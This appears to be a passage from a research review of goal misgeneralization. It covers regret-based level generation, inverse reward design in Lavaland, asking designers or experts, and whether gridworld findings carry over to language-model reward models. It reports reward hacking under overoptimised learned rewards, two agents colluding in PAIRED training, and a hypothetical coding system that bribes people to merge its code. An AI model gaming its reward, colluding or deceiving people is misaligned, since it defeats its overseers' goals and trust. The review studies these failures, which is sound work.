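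That last result is striking because the agent encounters so few of these levels by chance. Going by the researchers' settings, an ACCEL run in a cheese maze draws about 6,100 batches of 256 new levels, or 1.6 million levels. At 1 in 100,000, only about 16 would be distinguishing. The edits in these experiments never moved the cheese, so edited copies of a distinguishing level were normally distinguishing too, and a few originals and their copies could fill much of the store.

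The regret-based methods also used more computation, because they had to run the agent in extra levels to estimate its regret. In the cheese mazes, they took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for domain randomization. But more computation alone did not close the gap. The researchers extended domain randomization in the dish maze from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually learned the right goal. With smaller shares, they still did worse than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

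The thresholds of 10% and 1% apply to these particular mazes. When the input contained only one copy of the dish's position, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made it much less robust, while the regret-based methods did about equally well either way. In CoinRun, Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe randomizing the coin in 2% of levels as preventing the failure, but Langosco and colleagues report that it helped greatly and that larger shares helped more. Even if 2% was enough in CoinRun, a designer can't assume it will be enough in another game.

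A policy that performs well on average can still fail in particular cases. In tests that moved the cheese around a fixed maze, some policies trained on regret failed when the cheese was in certain cells.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. If it usually opens one chest in such a level and has never opened more, its estimated regret is 0, although a perfect agent would open all three. In an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages two, the estimate is 1. The adversary keeps the ordinary level, and ACCEL then makes more like it. PLR can't make similar levels, so the bad estimates did less damage.

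Other research on choosing training levels mostly aims to produce agents that can solve harder levels, and rarely tests whether they learn the wrong goal. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that the practical estimates of regret do not correlate with actual regret, and instead favoured levels with high "learnability", defined as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses this score, noting that exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

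Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. If the cheese is not in the corner, and a mouse that runs to the corner reaches the cheese only once in 100 attempts, the maze scores 0.0099. It would rank far below a maze that the mouse solves half the time, even though its true regret could be close to the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for wrong goals, so it is unknown whether this weakness matters in practice.

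In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes with a locked door. In most random levels the agent can walk around the door, and only in a few does it need to find the key first. Regret estimates based on the highest past return miss the hardest of these levels because the agent has never done well in them. Replay methods also fail in larger mazes, where random generation rarely produces a useful level. Mead and colleagues therefore trained a generator that builds each level as the agent explores it.

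The new estimate compares the agent's return with the highest return that its critic network predicted along the way. This could work well for finding levels where the agent pursues a wrong goal. If the critic still predicts a reward in an empty corner, the agent's low return there produces a high score. But the method also gives a score of 0 to any level that the agent has never solved, to avoid training on impossible ones. A mouse that always runs to the corner would never solve a level with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary could discard the levels needed to correct that behavior.

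Another option, used in PAIRED, is to train a second agent and use its return in place of the best possible return. The level generator and the second agent then both benefit when the first agent does badly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the generator and the second agent learned to collude. The generator learned to tell the two agents apart, and the researchers never fully explained how.

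*SPADE* (2026) applies regret to language models. One model designs tasks and writes a short hint for each, and the estimated regret is the average score with the hint minus the average without it. In one task the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, a regret of 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. If attempts fail both with and without the hint, the method treats the task as too hard. A hint that pointed towards the wrong goal could therefore make a useful task look too hard.

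### Levels that the generator cannot produce

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, PLR could not find any, and ACCEL could not create any because its edits never moved the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed each copy of a level one edit that moved the cheese to a random cell or, in keys and chests, randomly made either keys or chests scarce. With this version of ACCEL, agents learned the right goal under both ways of estimating regret, even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels. In a compromise version, the last edit reset the level to the original mix, so a copy of a distinguishing level usually stopped being one. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained with edits that did not move the cheese.

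The designer had to let the adversary move the cheese, but did not have to tell it that the corner was a proxy goal. Giving the adversary this kind of control is easy in a maze, where there are few objects to move. It is harder when the difference lies in something the designer never thought to vary. For example, an adversary that could only rearrange the 25-step episodes of Monster Gridworld would almost never produce a grid without monsters.

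Distinguishing levels can help even when they cover only some cheese positions. In another experiment, the cheese in these levels could appear only within a limited region around the corner, but the researchers tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly however large the region was. The regret-based methods found and repeated the few distinguishing levels, and in some cases their agents went to the cheese even when it was outside the region.

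### When the reward is learned

All of these experiments used the true reward, so they met the assumption that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. A learned reward may not meet this assumption.

Suppose the tile was always in the corner when people gave their judgements, and the learned reward favours the corner. An agent that walks to the corner then has no regret under the learned reward, wherever the tile is, so the adversary has nothing to correct. If the agent had instead learned to go to the tile, the adversary would pick levels with the tile outside the corner, and training on them would teach the agent to stop following the tile.

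Isolated errors in the learned reward are dangerous too. In the relearning example, cell X has a learned reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. An agent that correctly stays in its home cell for a reward of 1 per step has a true regret of 0 but a learned regret of 1 per step. The adversary would select levels where the agent can reach X, and training would teach it to go there. Under ordinary training, the agent might never have visited X often enough to learn this.

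Asking people about every level would take too long. At four seconds per answer, which is about what Christiano and colleagues measured, judging each of the 1.6 million levels in an ACCEL run would take more than 1,700 hours. The adversary could choose a few levels for people to judge, but it would have to calculate regret from the learned reward, which may be wrong. This could still expose an error like the one in X, because high regret under the learned reward means that either the policy or the reward is at fault. It would not expose the reward for the corner, because an agent that seeks the corner has no regret under that reward in any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage the agent to behave safely there.

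## Acting safely when the reward is uncertain

If lava first appears in a gridworld after an agent has been trained, the comparisons, demonstrations or hand-written reward used in training contain no information about what people think of it, but the agent still has to choose a route. It could plan with several possible rewards at once, ask a person, or treat the lava as if it were something familiar.

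Most of these options suit an agent that plans with a reward while it acts, such as a robot that searches a map for the best route. A trained policy chooses actions without using the reward, so its designer has to retrain it or let it ask an expert for help.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward that a designer wrote by hand. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, and the robot behaves well. But any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour, because none of the maps contained lava. The robot should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants on maps like those, and remain uncertain about what she wants on other maps.

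Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from this evidence. Let w̃ be the reward that Alice wrote, M̃ the training environment and w a candidate for the true reward. Each reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells. The probability of a candidate is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees Alice's reward. φ̃ contains the average feature counts of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows her reward, so w·φ̃ is the average true return of those routes if w is correct. A larger β means Alice more reliably writes rewards that lead to good behaviour. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

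For example, suppose the robot can reach the target in four steps across a patch of grass or in eight steps around it, and Alice loses 1 point per step. If the robot crosses the grass, she loses either 12 more points or none, with equal probability. Under the reward she wrote, the robot goes around the grass. Suppose it would also go around under half of the rewards she could have written, and that β is 0.5.

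If the true penalty for crossing the grass is 12, going round scores −8 and crossing scores −16, so the chance that Alice writes a reward that sends the robot round is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If there is no true penalty, crossing scores −4, and the chance is 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12. The probability that the grass matters is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 0.89. The size of the penalty she wrote makes no difference, since 5 and 500 both send the robot round.

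Lava has a count of zero on both routes, so its weight drops out of the formula. Seeing Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it requires planning with every reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those rewards. The other applies inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃. Candidate rewards can also come from other sources, such as an ensemble of reward networks, though networks fitted to the same data may make the same error.

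### Crossing or going round

After training, the robot comes to a patch of lava. It can cross in four steps or go around in eight, and each step still gives a reward of −1. Crossing the lava also gives a reward of −10, 0 or +10, each equally likely.

| Value of the lava | Cross | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

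A robot that plans using the average of the candidate rewards crosses the lava. Its uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because averaging over the candidates gives the same plan as using one reward equal to their mean. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava. If the lava was worth +10, the robot gives up 14 points by avoiding it and never finds out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a risk-averse robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

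Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages over a chosen share of the worst cases. Over the worst two-thirds, crossing averages −9, so the robot still goes around.

Another option is to subtract the variance from the average score, but this penalises scores above the average as much as scores below it. If the lava were worth either +10 or +30, crossing would score 6 or 26 and be better than going round in both cases. But the variance is 100, so subtracting it from the average of 16 gives −84, and the robot goes round. With worst-case planning, it would cross.

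The benefit of caution also depends on how good the candidate rewards are. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared average and cautious planning in 100 random 8 × 8 grids (*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the cautious policies optimised the average return over the worst 10% of candidate rewards. The table gives true returns on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

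| Method of estimating the candidates | Planning on the average | Cautious planning |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampler | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, the new, faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution made little difference when the estimates were accurate but a large difference with AVRIL, whose 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The demonstrations and the test came from the same grid, so the experiment measures uncertainty about unvisited cells, not about new kinds of terrain.

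A cautious robot may also fail to make progress. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for driving over uncertain terrain, uses CVaR to score each cell of a map, with a higher level of caution when the vehicle is moving fast and a lower one when it is barely moving.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true reward was for reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The researchers compared robots that followed the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case.

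There were four versions of the test. The robot could identify the terrain directly in the first two but not in the last two.

| Version | What the robot observes | Danger in following the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known terrain | A label for each type, including lava | The weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Two sensors | Labels for grass, dirt and target from each sensor | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
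| Hidden terrain, raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | A reward fitted only to samples of grass, dirt and targets gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Hidden terrain, classifier | A classifier's judgement of whether the cell is grass, dirt or target | The classifier may mistake lava for a target |

The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot had labels, inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava, and the robot went less often to cells that looked like a target to only one sensor. The results were about as good with raw observations, even though nobody had given the robot a way to recognise lava. Some of its candidate rewards would penalise lava's unusual combination of numbers, and the robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst case among the candidates.

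All methods did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot had a good chance of finding at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. Inverse reward design was difficult because Alice's reward used the classifier's output, while the candidates were weighted sums of the raw numbers. The method had to find weighted sums that reproduced the robot's training behaviour and work out which of their weights remained uncertain.

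Even in the easier versions, the measure favours caution, because it counts only touching lava as a failure. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The method also needs candidates that can represent the true reward. If Lavaland described each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of those values would fit what Alice wants.

### Why caution needs a reference point

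A candidate reward may include an arbitrary constant that adds the same amount to every route's score. This constant doesn't affect which route a robot chooses when it uses the average score across candidates, but it can reverse the choice when the robot uses the worst-case score.

Suppose 20 points are added to both routes in the case where the lava is worth −10. Crossing then scores 6 and going round scores 12, so going round is still better by 6. But the worst score for crossing is now −4, from the case where the lava is neutral, and the worst score for going round is still −8. The robot therefore crosses, although the two routes rank the same as before under every candidate.

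To prevent this, the planner can measure each route against a reference route under the same candidate reward, which cancels the constants. If the reference is going round, crossing is worth −6, +4 or +14 and going round is always worth 0, so the robot goes round.

The choice of reference also determines what the robot does by default. If the reference is going round, the robot will cross only if crossing is at least as good under every candidate. If the reference is crossing, going round is worth +6, −4 or −14, depending on the candidate, so the robot crosses.

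Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for measuring reward. Measuring from the starting state encourages the robot to stay put when it is very uncertain. Measuring from the average feature counts in training encourages it to repeat what it would have done in training. The third reference point adjusts for how much reward each candidate reward function makes available across all routes. The training counts worked best, and the researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Another reference point might do better on less similar maps.

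They also found that choosing a worst candidate separately at each step was much more reliable than choosing one for the whole route, probably because the planner had only a limited sample of candidates. Suppose a map has three new terrains, and each has a one-in-three chance of being bad in any given candidate, independently of the others. A sample of ten candidates has a 95% chance of including at least one bad value for each terrain, but only a 31% chance of including a candidate in which all three are bad.

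A robot that chooses the worst-case candidate reward separately at each step may plan for a combination that no single candidate contains. If either red or blue cells are harmful, but never both, it will still treat both as harmful.

### Asking about rewards

In the lava example, a robot that asks Alice which route she prefers can go round if the lava's reward is −10 and cross otherwise. Its average score is (−8 − 4 + 6) / 3 = −2, compared with −4 for planning with the average reward and −8 for planning for the worst case. Asking is therefore better than crossing without asking if the penalty for the question is less than 2 points.

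*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions for the designer. In each one, the designer picks from a few reward functions the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. A program chooses the question whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the true reward.

In their example, Alice is designing an agent to buy flights. She dislikes flying overnight but forgets to penalise it, because the best flight in training is during the day. Her final reward shows only which flight is best. Asking her to choose between a reward that picks a cheap overnight flight and one that picks a more expensive daytime flight shows which of these two worse options she prefers, which matters when the best flight is no longer available.

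The researchers tested this in the flight example and in Chilly World, a 10 × 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects that the agent should either approach or avoid. The objects appear in different places in the test grids. Small, randomly chosen questions led to better generalisation than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing the questions actively improved it further.

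The method is less useful if the candidate rewards have the wrong form. In one experiment, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the program assumed a simple weighted sum. Its uncertainty fell while its regret stayed high. An agent in this position has little reason to be cautious or to ask another question.

Questions about a training environment cannot determine the value of a feature that is absent from it. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by collecting environments the agent meets during use and asking the designer about them in batches. The designer answers the same question separately for each environment in the batch. Until the answers arrive, a risk-averse planner controls the agent.

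In 12 × 12 grids, the original method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With ten grids in a batch, one question was enough, although it required ten answers. When some features appeared only in later batches, the method needed about 40 answers.

While the agent was uncertain about the reward, the cautious planner took routes with more predictable rewards but earned much less than a planner that used the average. In Liampas's example grids, the cautious planner stayed close to the start. The loss disappeared only when the agent had almost identified the reward, and by then the planner that used the average was also performing optimally.

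Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that reducing uncertainty about every part of the reward can waste questions. If the grids where an agent will work contain no water, for example, it doesn't need to know how people feel about water. Their method instead picks the question that should leave the remaining candidates most similar in the new domain:

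maximise over questions Q: E[f(R, R′)]

R and R′ are two candidates drawn at random from those that remain plausible after the answer, and f measures how alike they are. For instance, f can measure whether they rank a set of routes from the new domain in the same order. Once all plausible candidates agree on the order, further questions have no value.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on a feeding task where the reward had to transfer from one model of robot arm to another, and on comments from two online forums. It did up to 85% better than choosing questions to reduce overall uncertainty. But the designer must already have examples that represent the new domain, so the method would not help with lava that nobody expected.

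Programs that followed an assumed formula answered the questions in all three papers. Liampas notes that a real person might find it hard to judge a reward function and suggests showing the routes it produces.

### Asking an expert during use

An agent can instead ask for help when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Whenever this agent asked for help, an expert agent trained with the coin in varied places chose the next action.

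At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. The researchers set the threshold for asking from its behaviour in training. For example, it might ask whenever its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. The agent always did better with help than without it, but it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the right-hand end.

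Running right had always worked, so the agent had no uncertainty when it passed the coin. Likewise, an agent that seeks the corner in the five-by-five grid would walk there confidently and have a reason to ask only when it found no tile.

The researchers then used a program that detects unusual observations. It did barely better than the first approach when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the images. But asking at random moments worked about as well as this, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure about its actions. Random questions probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

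To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

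The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. This fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to a CoinRun critic's value estimates. The evidence is still indirect, because the second program may not have used information about the coin that was in the representation. Training a probe to detect the coin from the agent's internal activity would be a more direct test.

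Detecting a change is easy in the five-by-five grid, because a program could list the states visited in training and request guidance whenever the agent reached a state not on the list. But in randomly generated mazes, almost every state is new, so the program would have to identify which differences matter.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark that tests how well an agent decides when to ask an expert. The agent has no contact with the expert during training.

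### Finding a second explanation of the reward

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm called ACE to find more than one explanation of a CoinRun agent's training rewards. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, recording images but receiving no reward. ACE compared these images with the training images and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

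The researchers tried two ways of handling the two rewards. One agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one scoring highly under each reward, and picked the right reward. This agent then trained on the chosen reward in the new levels, with no feedback from the true reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
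| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

Averaging the rewards helped here because an agent can often pursue both goals in the same level. That isn't possible with the lava, which the robot must either cross or avoid. Having a human choose helped more and required only one answer, though the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

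ACE needs access to the new levels before the agent has to perform well in them, and the true reward must be among the explanations it finds. The result shows that unlabelled levels can reveal a second goal in CoinRun. But the algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it produces the explanations, so other researchers can't easily tell when the method would work elsewhere.

### Treating the new as a version of the old

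A new situation can change how much a familiar feature matters. A robot can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu argue in *Context Matters* (2025) that a person's preference for safety is the same in both cases, so the robot shouldn't need a new reward.

The method adjusts each feature before the reward uses it. For example, when the stove is off, every distance from it should get the same value. To learn these adjustments, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one respects a particular feature better. It then asks separate questions to learn how the person weighs the adjusted features against each other.

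In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts leave out the 100 or 300 questions that each method used beforehand to learn its features.

Twelve people also taught the robot their own preferences. After 25 questions, they rated the adjusted features a better match than the originals, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Only half shared the same general preference about how close a sharp utensil should come to a person, so one person's answers may not suit another.

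The method requires features that people can understand, such as distance from the stove. Its questions came from randomly chosen states, which sometimes covered important contexts poorly. In the simulated tasks, the method did not fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

*GIFT* replaces new objects with familiar ones. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary robot behaviour and describes the person's intention, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the model checks whether it serves that intention. If so, the system treats the object as the corresponding one from training, and if not, as a distractor. The learned reward then scores the altered scene without retraining.

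For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush should also pack modelling clay. Matching by appearance might lead it to pack a scrubber, and matching by name a toothbrush. In tests with over 50 unseen objects, *GIFT* beat the next-best method at predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer, by 20% on two complex tasks and 7% on two simpler ones.

These tests gave the system a written description of each object, and such descriptions may be less accurate in practice. The system also doesn't ask for help or hold back when it is unsure of the intention. In Lavaland, a language model that took the intention to be "reach the target" might classify lava as a distractor. If the reward treats distractors as harmless, the robot would drive across the lava.

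### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Candidates that include something close to the true reward, and a suitable reference point | The robot avoids good things or does nothing |
| Questions about rewards | A designer's time, and environments that contain the uncertain feature | The program becomes confident in a reward of the wrong form |
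| An expert during use | Constant access to the expert, and an early sign that something has changed | The agent asks after its mistake |
| ACE | Unlabelled levels from the new setting, and more training there | The true reward is not among the explanations |
| Context-sensitive features | Understandable features, and questions that cover the relevant contexts | The robot misjudges contexts that the questions rarely covered |
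| GIFT | Descriptions of objects, and a correctly inferred intention | The system matches an object wrongly and does not ask |

Caution is most valuable when a mistake is irreversible and nobody is available to answer the robot's questions. When people can answer, caution can protect the robot while it waits, as in Liampas's method. Reinterpretation requires the least human effort during use, but a mistaken match can remove the uncertainty that would have made the robot stop or ask. If people's wishes have changed since training, even the correct interpretation of the old feedback gives the wrong reward.

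A fair comparison of these remedies needs both good and bad new objects. If the lava is always worth −10, going round is always right, and a cautious robot that plans for the worst does as well as one that asks Alice without losing points for asking. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the cautious robot averages 6 points less than the one that asks and 4 points less than one that always crosses.

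## Judging what gridworld results say about larger systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from grids, mazes and simulated robots, but some of the most widely used learned rewards help train language models. Whether a gridworld result is relevant to those models depends partly on the kind of claim it supports.

### Possibility, cause and frequency

One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The mouse that ran to the empty corner had trained on the correct reward, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal.

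Gridworlds are also good for finding the causes of wrong goals, because the tester can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In Monster Gridworld, for example, short training episodes caused agents to keep collecting useless shields. But short episodes may not be an important cause of wrong goals elsewhere.

The frequency of a failure is much harder to learn from a gridworld. A tester can count failures across levels and random seeds, but the count depends on which levels the designer chose. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show a wrong goal, so these examples reveal little about how likely one is. They suggest listing the features that stay fixed in training, varying them in testing, and counting the fraction that lead to a wrong goal. Results also differ between similar gridworlds. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, ordinary training needed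 about ten times the share of distinguishing levels that it needed in another, so neither figure is a good guess for a language model.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the CoinRun agent to explain how an AI system could learn a wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. The example supports that point but doesn't show how likely an advanced system is to do so. In their own extrapolation, Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that learned to get people to click "merge" on its code and eventually steals money to bribe them. They call the story "quite implausible" as written and argue only that no known technical reason rules out such a catastrophe.

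### Why small results may carry over

One cause of failure in gridworlds that does not depend on size is that the training data fit more than one goal. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* places no limit on the size of the environment, and its example is not a gridworld. In that example, an agent learns to predict whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right. It could learn to predict correctness or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both get a perfect training score, but they differ on code written to fool the engineer. Similarly, an agent trained with the tile always in the corner could learn to seek either the tile or the corner.

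The other cause is that optimisation leads to behaviour that the data barely cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes reward hacking as a distribution shift. People compare answers from one model, and training then produces a new model that writes different answers.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's answers has a flaw that the reward model scores above any good answer. Only 0.2% of random comparisons would include such an answer, so the error would hardly affect test accuracy. But if someone generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it has the flaw. The same calculation would apply to routes through a grid.

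Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models in 2022. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the resulting curve as

true reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂KL

where KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. With d₀ = 0, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, for example, the true reward rises to 2.5 at a KL of 25, then falls back to 0 at a KL of 100. The learned reward keeps rising throughout.

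Later work has found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, and the model's performance can start to fall before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

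These arguments show that a larger system can fail in the same way, but not that it will, because the goal a learning method favours may well change with the system's size. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise it, a useful warning rather than a theorem about every reward model.

### Why they may not

The agents in most gridworld experiments start with random parameters and learn about the tile only by collecting rewards. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about coins, goals and harm, so if the data fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", it may favour the goal that a person would be more likely to have in mind.

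A language model's training data are more varied than a gridworld agent's. A coin can easily stay in one place through 100,000 generated levels, but a similar coincidence is less likely to hold across training comparisons that cover thousands of topics. Users can also tell a language model in words to get the coin, which is impossible with most gridworld agents.

The strongest evidence for this side comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on votes for answers in public forums. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board chose the better answer 83.3% of the time on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 84.4% for a model trained on the whole network. On a set of real users' preferences, the mathematics model scored 62.9% and the whole-network model scored 62.8%. A model that learns a reward in one corner of a grid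 has no comparable knowledge to apply elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons. Larger models and those trained on more data were steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off-topic. This suggests that some of the errors agents exploit come from too little training and would shrink with scale. But the models did not clearly improve on tests of subjective preference. The researchers think this is partly because some of these tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while the larger models had become more neutral about style.

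Varied training data can still share a feature that makes two goals indistinguishable. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She had always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" fitted the data equally well. The data could cover thousands of restaurants and friends without separating the two goals.

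### Failures that a small grid can miss

A grid can also make a method look safer than it is. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, training the original agent for longer made the learned rewards worse in HalfCheetah but not in a 10 × 10 grid. They suggest that small grids leave little room for a gradual decline. If so, testing more grids of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. New agents trained on learned rewards have also failed in more complex tasks, such as Atari games, but McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the cause is the same.

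Disagreement between people is also easy to miss, because gridworld experiments often use one simulated judge. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, explained how such disagreement can distort a learned reward. Suppose everyone values a red tile at 7 and a green tile at 5, while half of the judges value a blue tile at 16 and the other half at 0. Blue has the highest average value, at 8. But red wins every comparison with green and half of those with blue, while blue wins half of its comparisons with each. If every pair appears equally often, the learned reward ranks red first.

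The standard method in effect counts how many alternatives each option beats, so it loses how strongly people feel. Hadfield-Menell's group instead trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores, and a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. They applied this to language data in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data given to the reward model didn't show which standard was used. The predicted range was wider for answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

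This is a limit of the usual experiments rather than of gridworlds, which could include two groups of judges. The problem remains relevant to recent reward models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts that expressed different users' preferences, and the best model ranked the right answer first only 49.27% of the time.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models transfer between datasets of human or AI preferences. They used three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. They tested each reward model on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two in the same category.

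Their main subject was weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" learned from half of the training data with the original labels, then labelled the other half. A larger "student" learned only from the teacher's labels. The students had about 8 billion parameters and the teachers between 1 and 2 billion. The researchers also trained the larger models on the original labels for comparison.

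A large Llama student trained on a teacher's labels for the dataset HelpSteer3 chose the better answer 75.7% of the time on new HelpSteer3 examples. On Anthropic Helpful, another helpfulness dataset, it scored 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The same model scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, and 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. So of the 18.2-point gap between 54.4% and 72.6%, 11.6 points came from the change of dataset and 6.6 from the teacher's labels.

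This was one of the worst cases. Across all 24 transfers, changing the dataset lowered performance by 5.22 points on average, and using the teacher's labels lowered it by another 1.15 under the simplest training method. The table shows the Llama models trained on the original labels, which isolates the effect of the dataset.

| Test dataset | Accuracy when trained on the same dataset | Accuracy when trained on another |
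|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic Helpful), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic Helpful), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic Harmless), 96.5% (RAIL) |
| RAIL | 91.1% | 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 90.2% (Anthropic Harmless) |

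Models were usually less accurate on datasets they weren't trained on, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on other datasets did better than the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Testers therefore can't assume that unfamiliar data will always reduce accuracy.

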